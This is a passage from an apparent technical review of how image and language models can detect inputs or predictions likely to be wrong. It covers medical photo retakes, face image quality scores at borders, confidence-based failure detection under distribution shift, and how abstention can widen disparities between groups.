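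In the benchmark, 31% to 49% of cases were mixed, depending on the dataset, meaning that the model classified some of their photographs correctly and others wrongly. This left much room for improvement, but the available signals were too weak to exploit it fully. Within mixed cases, confidence separated correctly from wrongly classified photographs with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70. Similarity to the other photographs was barely better than chance, and the length of the feature vector was no better than chance.

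Like the perfect ordering of a risk-coverage curve, the perfect selector requires knowing which answers were right. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of being right on each of two photographs, and nothing observable distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It will be right on at least one photograph in 84% of cases, so the perfect selector would gain 24 points, although no signal could indicate which photograph to pick. Some of the 19.6 points may be unattainable for the same reason.

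The benchmark tests choosing among images rather than refusal, since every case gets an answer. Its AUROC leaves out cases where the model is wrong on every photograph, which is where abstaining would help most. These made up 59% of cases on SCIN. Confidence might be better or worse at finding them than at ranking photographs in cases where the model is right on some and wrong on others. None of the selectors measured sharpness or lighting, so the results also don't show how well an ordinary quality score would do.

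In the benchmark, two images of the same case received different predictions 50% of the time on average. Some of these differences arise because the photographs show different body sites, but the perfect selector also gained 14.5 and 21.7 points on the two datasets of repeated images of one lesion. These are ordinary clinical photographs, so a model can fail without warning on an image that no one would consider defective.

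### Retaking the photograph first

A quality check is easiest to justify while the patient is still in front of the camera, because a retake costs much less than a referral. In the glaucoma study, the 23% error rate among refused patients could easily justify another photograph, though it may not justify sending all of them to a specialist.

Unnecessary refusals also matter less when a retake is quick. The averaged ultrasound check refused 14% of the usable images, which would be unacceptable if each refusal meant a referral. Baum and colleagues designed it to prompt the operator to repeat the scan at the same place on the body, and a probe that records ten frames per second can supply a replacement almost at once. But they tested the check on stored images, so they didn't measure whether operators improved their scans in response.

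Staff can fix many poor images, as the retakes and dilating drops in the IDx-DR trial showed. Duggal and colleagues report that bad lighting and power problems initially made 26% of images ungradable. After the clinics set up dark rooms, adjusted the equipment and made other changes, 95.6% were gradable. Patients sat in the dark for at least two minutes before being photographed so that their pupils would widen without drops. Dr. Lim, quoted in The Hospitalist, calls ungradable images a "fixable" problem if photographers receive monitoring as well as initial training.

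A prompt to retake a photograph only works if the software recognises poor images. The Danish staff had learned to judge quality themselves, but they also knew that RetinaLyze was supposed to detect poor photographs, and a few relied on it entirely. The camera showed each new image for two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look more closely. Since the program never rejected an image, those who relied on it had no reason to take another. In such a clinic, a check that misses poor images could do more harm than no check at all.

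More usable photographs don't guarantee more correct diagnoses. A direct test would run the model on both the rejected photograph and its replacement, then compare each answer with an independent diagnosis. It would also have to record which patients still had no usable image after the retake, because those failures are more likely to come from the eye itself.

For those patients, more retakes waste time, and a remote specialist can often do little with the same images. In Mexico City, ophthalmologists reviewed the photographs of patients refused by the retinal disease check and found 76.9% of them ungradable too. These patients need an in-person eye exam, but a referral doesn't ensure they get one. In the Indian study, the health centre referred 64 people, and the researchers could confirm follow-up visits for only nine. Eleven of the others said they hadn't gone because of the harvest.

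## Do face image quality scores predict recognition errors?

Researchers can run much larger tests of quality scores in face recognition than in medicine. Passport and visa records normally show whether two photographs are of the same person, so researchers can count errors without an expert's diagnosis.

In face verification, software compares a new photograph, called the probe, with a stored one, called the reference. At an automated border gate, the probe comes from the gate's camera and the reference from the chip in the passport. The software turns each photograph into a list of features, computes how similar the two lists are, and accepts the pair as one person if the similarity reaches a match threshold t. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach t. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of one person don't, and its rate is

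FNMR = (same-person pairs with similarity below t) / (all same-person pairs).

Blur, bad lighting or a turned head can lower the similarity. A quality score should reveal these problems from the probe alone, so the traveller can try again. But the score can't show how much the traveller has aged since the passport picture was taken.

### The standard and its reference software

ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard from 2025, sets out how software should measure the quality of a face image. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability of Face Image Quality Measures* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard defines a unified quality score and 27 component measures. The unified score is a whole number from 0 to 100 that should predict recognition performance. The components cover single properties, such as sharpness or head pose. To check for an open mouth,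 for example, software divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the eyes to the chin.

Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is the standard's free reference software. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security developed it, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border databases, now helps maintain it. Its unified score comes from MagFace, a recognition network trained to give longer feature vectors to faces that are easier to recognise, so the length of the vector indicates quality. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) includes four example photographs with scores of 84, 61, 26 and 7.

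The OFIQ project was intended for border control, particularly the EU's Entry/Exit System, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). That system has stored travellers' face images and fingerprints since October 2025. The standard covers three uses: photographs for identity documents, enrolment in a database, and probe images for immediate recognition. A poor passport photograph can cause errors for ten years, while a traveller whose probe image fails can usually try again or go to an officer.

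### From quality scores to an error curve

Researchers test a quality score with an error-versus-discard curve. They fix the match threshold, discard the lowest-scored images step by step, and recompute the FNMR each time. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, illustrates this with eight probes, three of which fail to match:

| Probes discarded | Latest probe discarded | FNMR | FNMR with ideal discarding |
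|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 1 | quality 27, failed | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 2 | quality 29, matched | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 3 | quality 32, failed | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | quality 57, matched | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | quality 68, matched | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | quality 74, failed | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

This is a risk-coverage curve read from full coverage downwards, with false non-matches as the only errors. Ideal discarding removes the three failures first. Discarding by the actual score removes two of them in the first three discards, but the third failure has a score of 74, higher than three probes that match.

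At a quality threshold of 50, the system discards three probes. One of them would have matched, so the "incorrect sample discard rate" is 1 in 8. One of the five remaining probes fails, so the "incorrect sample accept rate" is also 1 in 8. Busch and colleagues want testers to report both rates together because they depend on the same threshold. They also recommend a separate curve for false matches, which matter more for security and don't appear in this curve.

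### Results from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs this test on border-crossing photographs that developers never see. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes two sets. In Entry-to-Visa, the probes are medium-quality webcam photographs taken on arrival at airports, and the references are high-quality photographs like those in visa applications. In Kiosk-to-Entry, the probes come from kiosks and the references are the arrival photographs. The kiosk photographs vary more in pose, lighting and background, and more of them are of very poor quality.

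In NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) compute quality scores only for the webcam photographs in the Entry-to-Visa set. They average the false non-match rate (FNMR) over 15 accurate recognition algorithms, each from a different developer. For the main ranking, they set the match thresholds to give an FNMR of 1%, then remove the lowest-scored 1% or 5% of the images. With an ideal quality score, removing the lowest-scored 1% would reduce the FNMR to zero.

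The best Entry-to-Visa result in August 2025 was an FNMR of 0.30% after removing 5% of the images, according to Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, a page from the company whose software came first among 56 entries. For 10,000 photographs, these rates imply roughly the following:

| | Failed to match | Matched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 29 | 9,471 | 9,500 |
| Discarded | 71 | 429 | 500 |
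| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The score clearly predicts errors, although most of the discarded photographs would have matched. About 14% of them failed to match, compared with 0.3% of the other photographs, and they accounted for 71 of the 100 failures.

NIST lists OFIQ's unified score as secunet_003, after the German company that submitted it. Busch calls OFIQ the best performer on NIST's error-versus-discard curves. But in September 2025, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* reported that Daon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD led on the entry photographs, and Pixel Solutions led on the kiosk photographs. Software that secunet submitted in 2023 was still in the top five in several categories. The claims may differ because the curve on which Busch and colleagues show OFIQ ahead starts from an FNMR of 5%,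 whereas the ranking starts from 1%. Newer entries may also have overtaken OFIQ.

Quality scores remove a larger share of the errors when few images fail. NIST found them more effective with a starting false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.5% than with 5%. A stricter match threshold also rejects pairs that score just below it, and the photographs in those pairs may have no obvious defect.

Yang reports that discarding the lowest-scoring 5% of images generally leaves a higher FNMR for kiosk images than for entry images. Poor ranking by the scores may not be the reason. If much more than 5% of the kiosk images look poor, the few that fail to match may not all be among those discarded. Some failures may also come from the reference photographs, which are only of medium quality and which the software didn't score.

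### The Homeland Security study

A study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reached a much less favourable conclusion about OFIQ. Yevgeniy Sirotin, Jerry Tipton and John Howard of the Maryland Test Facility, and Arun Vemury of DHS, tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value 'extremely limited' for its biometrics use cases* reported the results in January 2026.

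The systems matched faces with very low OFIQ scores with high accuracy, and filtering images by the unified score "did not substantially reduce error rates". Taking another photograph sometimes brought no significant gain in quality for the extra time and effort. However, the researchers saw a possible benefit in using OFIQ to choose among several images of one person. The article gives neither error rates nor the number of images, so we can't tell whether the filter caught few of the errors or there were few to catch.

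Christoph Busch, who helped to develop OFIQ, responded to the study at a meeting of the tool's users. He argued that the size of the dataset and the choice of systems, which came from 15 vendors, made the study less applicable to the group's goals, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*.

The objection about size could be serious, since 1,000 comparisons with an FNMR of 1% would contain only about ten errors. The objection about the vendors is harder to assess, because NIST's own test also uses algorithms from 15 developers, and a border agency needs a score that works with the product it has bought. The two sides also overlap, since Sirotin and Howard contributed to the 2024 report on demographic variability, along with Busch and NIST's Patrick Grother and Joyce Yang.

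### How both results can be right

A quality score can rank images well even when recognition algorithms match most of the images it scores low. In the Daon example, the algorithms matched 86% of the discarded photographs, but these were still almost 50 times as likely to fail as the rest.

The more accurate the recogniser, the more often low-scored images match. Suppose only 20 of 10,000 travellers' photographs fail to match, and a perfect ranking puts all 20 among the 500 lowest-scored. Discarding those 500 would lower the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0.2% to zero, but 5% of travellers would have to repeat the photograph, even though 480 of the 500 discarded photographs (96%) would have matched.

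Such low error rates are realistic for good photographs. *Why measure quality* (Grother, 2021) lists an algorithm that failed to rank the right person first in 0.17% of searches. When the match also had to exceed a strict threshold, the miss rate was 0.50%. These figures come from searches of a large database, not one-to-one comparisons, but they show how few errors some systems leave for a quality filter to prevent. NIST's test doesn't show this effect because it sets the threshold so that all 15 algorithms start with an FNMR of 1%, however accurate they are. An operator would instead choose a threshold that keeps false matches rare and accept the resulting FNMR.

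A better recogniser may also change which images fail. If it handles blur and turned heads, the remaining errors may come from ageing, an old reference or a mislabelled record, none of which a quality score can detect in the probe. The score would then be worse at predicting the remaining errors. NIST's finding that scores work better at a starting FNMR of 0.5% doesn't rule this out, because NIST reached that rate by loosening the match threshold for the same algorithms, which leaves their most difficult pairs as errors.

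Capture conditions differ as well. Sirotin (2021) describes DHS's yearly trials at the Maryland facility as a high-throughput setting without an attendant, in which the team had tested more than 200 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms. Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool* reports that systems in the 2022 trial matched 95% of people, and that a DHS representative attributed 75% of the errors to image capture problems. But if the camera misses a face altogether, OFIQ has no image to score, so a quality filter can't prevent that error, though a better camera might.

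Using quality scores to choose the best of several frames avoids much of the difficulty, because it doesn't require a threshold that carries over from another camera. Grother listed this use in a 2020 NIST talk, but warned against using quality scores as a replacement for matching.

A border database may keep an enrolment photograph for years and compare it with images from many cameras and recognition systems, so a retake can prevent repeated errors. NIST considers quality control critical for such stored references. OFIQ could therefore be worth using at enrolment even if it adds little at a gate with a strong recogniser. The DHS findings don't refute this, but NIST's curves don't measure the long-term benefit because they cover only single comparisons. As with medical retakes, a direct test would use both the rejected photograph and its replacement, comparing each with later images of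 the same person.

### Scores by age, sex and skin colour

A single quality threshold can refuse some groups more often than others. In the largest test of this for OFIQ, Gentric (2024, *OFIQ Evaluation*) used 8 million images of 4 million people, with sex and nationality taken from their passports. A threshold on the unified score that discarded 1% of men's images discarded 2.7% of women's, and one that discarded 0.1% of men's images discarded 0.31% of women's. The gap appeared in both passport pictures and live photographs, and in every country tested.

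Gentric works for IDEMIA, which sells face recognition and submits its own quality software to NIST, so the company had an interest in the result. The test used OFIQ 1.0.0. Version 1.0.2 later fixed several errors, and one of the developers advises against using anything older.

Busch and colleagues describe a study by Kabbani and colleagues that seems to contradict Gentric. Kabbani and colleagues found no clear differences in the unified score between men and women, between three age groups from 20 to 80, or across the ten levels of the Monk skin tone scale. But they compared the overall shape of the score distributions in four much smaller datasets, one with only 19 people. A modest shift in a distribution can have a large effect at its lower end. If men's and women's scores followed bell curves of the same width, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations would produce Gentric's 1% for men and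 2.7% for women. With the same shift, a threshold at the men's median would discard 50% of men's images and 66% of women's, a much smaller ratio.

Fairness measures based on average quality scores can miss differences in discard rates between groups. Busch and colleagues give an example with three invented groups whose mean scores are 72, 84 and 90. A measure that compares the means gives a fairness of 0.93 out of 1, while one based on discard rates gives 0.3. The second measure takes the difference between the highest and lowest group discard rates at each threshold, averages it over all thresholds, and subtracts the result from 1.

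Skin colour strongly affects some component measures. In the Kabbani study, darker skin clearly lowered the scores for average brightness and dynamic range, the spread between dark and light tones. Gentric found that when thresholds on lighting measures discarded 1% of images of lighter-skinned people, they could discard more than 20% of images of darker-skinned people, though the skin tones were software estimates. These measures conflict with Sirotin's principle that quality is a property of the image, not of the person in it.

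The evidence on skin colour and the unified score is weaker. NIST found slightly lower unified scores in well-lit application photographs of West Africans of both sexes and of East African women. Gentric's large dataset had too few African passports to test this.

Unequal discard rates don't by themselves show that a score is wrong. Busch notes that most studies have found lower recognition accuracy for women and children, so some of the extra discards could be correct predictions of errors. Gentric doesn't report how many of the discarded images in the large dataset would have failed to match. In eight smaller datasets, however, every image came from a successful recognition, so all discards were unnecessary, and the unified score still discarded more women than men. To find out how common unnecessary discards are, testers need the incorrect discard and accept rates for each group, as Busch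 and colleagues recommend.

A quality component can penalise people who wear glasses without predicting errors. In a test of 85 good photographs, OFIQ counted transparent glasses as covering up to about 15% of the face, but the glasses had no significant effect on the unified score or on how well the faces matched. A strict limit on how much of the face may be covered would therefore refuse people for wearing glasses, and would refuse older people more often if more of them wear glasses. Busch and colleagues suggest setting the limit no lower than 14.6%. Their alternative is to retrain the software to ignore transparent glasses, because a looser limit would also let through other objects that cover the face.

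## Does a classifier's confidence still rank its errors after a shift?

A quality score rates the photograph, but a model can fail on a good photograph. Confidence comes from the model itself, so it might predict errors on a new source better than a quality score does. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the FD-Shifts benchmark. Earlier researchers had mostly tested confidence, novelty scores and trained error signals separately, each on a narrow range of errors.

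The researchers trained classifiers on six image collections, consisting of wildlife photographs, tissue slides from several hospitals, house numbers, and three sets of everyday photographs, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some test images showed a new variety of a known class, such as tissue from a new hospital. Others had one of 15 corruptions, such as blur, at one of five strengths. The rest belonged to new classes, some similar to the training classes (a digit left out of training) and some very different (house numbers shown to a model trained on animals and vehicles).

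The signals included top probability, entropy, the largest logit, and versions of these averaged over 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Three others required special training, including ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The researchers tested these signals with convolutional networks, then retested most of the signals with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. They computed Mahalanobis distance only for the transformer.

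None of the methods from the literature beat top probability across the full range of shifts. Top probability, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. The table shows the transformer's AURC, the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, as a percentage:

| Training data | Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
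|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Same source | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | New varieties | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Tissue slides | New hospital | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Wildlife | New camera locations | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| House numbers | With unseen digits | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| House numbers | With CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in the last two rows, where the test included new classes and left out errors on familiar images. But on wildlife photographs with unseen animals, it did worse than top probability (36.0% against 26.7%).

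Top probability is hard to beat, but that doesn't make it safe. With a convolutional network on tissue slides, top probability's AURC rose from 1.0% at familiar hospitals to 14.3% at a new one. ConfidNet did slightly better at the new hospital, at 13.2%. The signal from Deep Gamblers, another trained method, had the lowest AURC at the familiar hospitals (0.4%) but reached 21.8% at the new one. Results on these slides varied so much between training runs that the researchers averaged ten runs.

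The transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional networks on five of the six datasets because it made fewer errors. Its error AUROC was about the same. A clinic that upgrades its model may therefore see fewer wrong answers without getting a better signal of which answers are wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that can make top probability look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and values very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so the model's most confident answers tie and can't be ranked. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the transformer's answers. Switching to 64 bits raised the error AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the model. In some earlier comparisons, other methods may have beaten top probability only because of this rounding.

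The convolutional networks were small even for 2022, so their results may not hold for newer models. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, a later paper that uses the FD-Shifts definition of failure, also concludes that novelty detectors suit this task poorly. But it claims that a trained method can do better, with an AURC on CIFAR-100 more than 5% better than the previous best. The method trains the model less strongly towards high confidence on unusual examples, such as a picture of a human body with a horse's head labelled "horse". It then calculates confidence from the direction of the logit vector, ignoring its length.

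### Ranking errors and stating their probability

Confidence can be well calibrated without ranking errors well. It is well calibrated if, for example, answers with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong 10% of the time. A model that is wrong on 30% of its inputs and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Another model might give 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error. A confident error is a ranking failure only if some right answers have lower confidence.

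The FD-Shifts results also show that similar calibration doesn't guarantee similar error ranking. Once converted into probabilities, the transformer's Mahalanobis distances were about as well calibrated as its softmax confidence, but they ranked most errors worse. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that methods for improving calibration can fail to improve error ranking or even worsen it, according to both Liang and colleagues and *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*.

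### Margins instead of probabilities

Liang and colleagues looked for a better ranking without retraining the classifier. Besides the margin between the two largest logits, they use a "geometric" margin. If wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and constant that turn the features f(x) into the logit for class j, then

dⱼ = (wⱼ · f(x) + bⱼ) / ‖wⱼ‖

geometric margin = largest dⱼ − second-largest dⱼ.

Dividing by the length of wⱼ stops a class from scoring highest just because it has large weights. Suppose two classes have logits of 6 and 2, and weight vectors of length 3 and 1. The ordinary margin is 4, but both distances are 2 (6/3 and 2/1), so the geometric margin is zero.

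In a simulation with four overlapping classes, the geometric margin mainly rejected points near the boundaries between classes. Top probability rejected points near the centre, where all four classes meet, but accepted some points on the boundary between two classes. After a small random shift, most errors still lay near the boundaries, so the margin remained the better signal. After a large shift, the classes mixed thoroughly and the margin was no longer better at high coverage.

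The researchers then tested pretrained classifiers on mixtures of familiar and shifted inputs. The table gives the average selective risk, first over coverages up to 10% and then over all coverages:

| Test set | Logit margin | Top probability | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, corrupted copies and new classes | 0.3% / 5.4% | 5.2% / 6.6% | 1.2% / 7.2% |
| Wildlife at old and new locations | 1.8% / 10.0% | 1.4% / 10.1% | 8.2% / 10.7% |
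| Amazon reviews by old and new users | 1.8% / 14.2% | 1.9% / 14.0% | 16.1% / 20.1% |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the margin ranked the safest answers clearly better than top probability did. But about 93% of that test set was corrupted copies and less than 2% was new classes, so the first row mostly shows results on artificially damaged images. On wildlife photographs and reviews, where the shifts were natural, the two did about equally well.

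When the ImageNet test contained only familiar images and images from new classes, setting a stricter threshold on top probability could raise the error rate among the answers given. Average selective risk was 7.5% over coverages up to 50%, but 13.1% over coverages up to 10%. Evidently, some of the classifier's most confident answers were for images from the new classes. Using the margin instead largely avoided this problem, with an average risk of 1.0% over the strictest thresholds.

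Extra training didn't reliably produce a better signal either. Liang and colleagues held the classifier fixed and compared simple formulas with the selection head from SelectiveNet, the jointly trained network described earlier. The selection head matched the margin on CIFAR-10 but did worse than both the margin and top probability on ImageNet.

### Confident errors on medical images

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended the FD-Shifts approach to four biomedical tasks. They simulated corruption by blurring, distorting, brightening, darkening or adding noise to images. They also held out images from particular clinics or batches, and particular kinds of lesion. With top probability as the signal, the AURC was:

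| Task | Same source | Corrupted | New clinic or batch | New kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

Again, none of the published methods beat top probability across the range of shifts, though averaging it over dropout runs usually helped a little. On chest X-rays from a new source, for example, averaging lowered the AURC from 23.1% to 22.1%. Bungert and colleagues judged the systems not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

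To find out why some errors had high confidence, the researchers plotted the classifier's features and looked at the images behind individual points. At one new clinic, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, some malignant skin lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. They looked like the benign lesions the classifier was trained on, and their features lay deep among the benign ones. The classifier classified them as benign, and ConfidNet gave these errors high confidence.

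The study's "acquisition shift" holds out a clinic, which changes the patients as well as the cameras. The brighter images may come from the camera, and the smaller, rounder lesions from different patients. Artificial brightening also produced confident errors, by making a malignant lesion look smoother and more like a benign one.

The average risk at new skin clinics was still only 0.8%, so errors of this kind were rare among all answers. A dermatologist may not find that reassuring, because a model can miss many cancers and still have a low error rate if most lesions are benign.

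The best signal also depended on the clinic. The method of DeVries and Taylor, one of the trained signals in FD-Shifts, ranked first when the new data came from Memorial Sloan Kettering but did poorly when they came from Hospital Clinic Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. Developers who choose a signal because it worked at one new clinic may therefore choose the wrong one for the next.

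### The dispute over novelty detection

A novelty score is a limited remedy for confident errors on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that their small network barely recognised dogs as unfamiliar, and that much larger networks had the same limits.

They first asked how well any method could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a model's features. For each of several ImageNet models, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on features from both groups, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images. When those images were chosen to resemble ImageNet but belong to other classes, even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect for the largest model, which had trained on images from across the internet.

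Actual detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because most features didn't help distinguish unfamiliar data from familiar data. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar dataset raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made the score worse at detecting others, so developers can't select them in advance.

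Across 14 models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Some familiar images rightly received low confidence because they showed several objects with different valid labels.

Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies as well:

- Training the model to be uncertain on a set of unfamiliar images improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
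- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in it. A model that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles as unfamiliar but not hamsters.
- Measuring uncertainty about the model's own parameters became less useful as the familiar training data grew, because the parameters became more certain while the new classes remained unknown.

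Their argument concerns recognising inputs from a new source, so it applies only partly to abstention. Low confidence on a photograph of several objects is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but abstaining may be right if the model is likely to name the wrong object. They also count it as a failure when a language model trained on one set of sentence pairs doesn't flag pairs from another set, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may label many of those pairs correctly.

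The oracle's limit may not be absolute either, because the oracle is linear and a more flexible detector might separate features that it cannot. FD-Shifts also found novelty scores useful for detecting some new classes, and Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. None of this lets developers predict which unfamiliar inputs a detector will miss.

### When a high score means something else

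Confidence formulas can also fail because a model's output means something different from what the formula assumes. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that use CT scans to predict how long patients with head and neck cancer will survive or go without a relapse. They used scans from 2,366 patients, training on one scanner setting at a time and testing on another. The settings were pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current.

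These models divide the future into eight intervals, and their logits express the risk of death or relapse over time. Many novelty scores designed for classifiers treat large logits as a sign of a familiar input. The energy score, for instance, is

energy score = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

In the survival models, scans with familiar settings tended to produce strongly negative logits, while scans with new settings produced logits closer to zero. For example, invented logits of −6, −5 and −4 for a familiar scan give a score of −3.6, while −3, −2 and −1 for an unfamiliar scan give −0.6. The higher score wrongly makes the unfamiliar scan look more familiar.

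For overall survival, the energy score separated new settings from old ones with an average AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring a patient's hazard instead, which is the chance of the event in an interval given that it hasn't happened yet. Their score adds up the differences between the patient's predicted hazards and the training average:

HazardDev = Σᵢ [h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ)].

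HazardDev had an average AUROC of 0.59. Reversing the energy score would also have given 0.59, so the energy score contained nearly the same information with the wrong sign. Reversing it wouldn't always help, though, because the original score's AUROC was slightly above 0.5 in one of the 16 combinations of outcome and scanner setting. A weakness of HazardDev is that it gives a high novelty score to anyone with a high predicted risk, including a very sick patient with an ordinary scan.

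These AUROCs measure how well a score detects a new scanner setting, not a wrong prediction. The drop in the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of risk, measures how much the new setting harms predictions. When slice thickness changed, the C-index for regional relapse fell from 0.74 to 0.58, but HazardDev barely detected the change (AUROC 0.52). A new exposure time was easier to detect (0.62) but reduced the C-index for overall survival only from 0.73 to 0.69. Over all 16 combinations, the rank correlation between the AUROC and the drop in the C-index was 0.05. Each test set had only 100 patients, so the individual figures are uncertain.

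### Error predictors on film ratings

A model trained to predict errors can lose accuracy too. *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a single-author paper from 2026, tested one on MovieLens, a public set of 100,000 film ratings. One model predicted how a user would rate a film, and the error predictor used that predicted rating, its square and the number of earlier ratings to identify the 5% of predictions with the largest errors.

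Its AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training ratings to 0.62 on the test ratings when the test ratings came from a later period, from 0.71 to 0.61 when they came from new users, and from 0.70 to 0.61 when they were for new films. The paper attributes these drops to distribution shift, since large errors had different causes in the new data.

Shift may not explain the whole drop. The comparison is between training and test data, and the first model had already been fitted to the training ratings. Errors above the cut-off rose from 5% of training predictions to between 14% and 16% of test predictions, but some of that rise would probably have occurred on new ratings from the old source too. A fair test would include a held-out sample from that source.

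A weaker error predictor could still be useful. The next table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error in stars, after the system refused the predictions it trusted least:

| Test ratings and signal | None refused | 10% refused | 25% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, number of earlier ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later period, number of earlier ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
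| Later period, predicted error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Later period, disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

The number of ratings a user had already given helped choose which predictions to refuse for new users, where the problem was missing data. It failed for the later period, when users with long histories may have changed their tastes. Using it to refuse 25% of the predictions from that period left a larger error than answering everything. Predicted error and disagreement among models still helped a little. Refusing at random changed the error by up to 0.003 in either direction.

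### A lower error rate that leaves one group worse off

A signal can also work on average while failing for some of the people it affects. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, found that abstaining can widen differences in accuracy between groups even as overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model screens 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B, and a threshold refuses 200 of the 1,000:

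| | Wrong with no threshold | Wrong among answers with a threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 28 of 700 (4%) | 87.5% |
| Group B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 50% |
| Both | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 73 of 800 (9%) | 80% |

The threshold cuts the overall error rate by almost half, but group B gets fewer answers and a larger share of them are wrong. A clinic that looks only at the last row would miss this. Only 35 of the 100 group B patients the system refuses would have received a wrong answer, so refusing patients at random would have served this group better.

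*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* explains such cases using margins. Here the margin M combines confidence with correctness: it is positive for a right answer, negative for a wrong one, and further from zero when the model is more confident. A threshold τ keeps the answers at both ends, so for each group

accuracy among answers = P(M ≥ τ) / [ P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ) ].

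For group B in the example, the threshold keeps 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones. The refused answers near zero include 65 right ones, so more right answers are refused than kept. This can happen when a model relies on a clue that usually accompanies the disease but points to the wrong answer in one group. The model then makes confident errors in that group and has low confidence in some of its right answers.

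*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of methods for handling distribution shift, summarises a warning sign from the same work. A model's accuracy for each group before it abstains on any inputs strongly indicates how large the disparity will become. In the example, the error rates of 10% and 40% were visible before anyone set a threshold.

Abstention can work well when the model is already equally accurate for all groups. Jones and colleagues trained such models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. This method usually requires group labels during training, and a new clinic may have groups that the training data didn't record. Equal accuracy also doesn't ensure equal coverage. If the system refuses half of the inputs from one group and an eighth from another, the first group has more retakes,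 referrals and waiting, even if the answers it gets are just as accurate.

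## Can a language model tell that its input is inadequate?

An input to a language model is inadequate if even a perfect model couldn't justify a definite answer from it. This can happen in several ways:

- An unreadable scan: a photographed prescription may be too blurred to show whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams.
- A missing premise: nobody can work out a dog's dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.
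- A false premise: "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no correct answer, because she won two.
- Retrieved text that lacks the answer: many systems search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model, and those passages may cover the topic without answering the question.

A model can also fail on an adequate input, because it lacks a fact or makes a reasoning error. A new photograph or a missing detail such as a dog's weight would fix an inadequate input, but a question beyond the model's ability should go to a person or a better model. Low confidence doesn't distinguish between the two problems. An inadequate input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer either, since a model may answer correctly from memory when the retrieved passage is useless.

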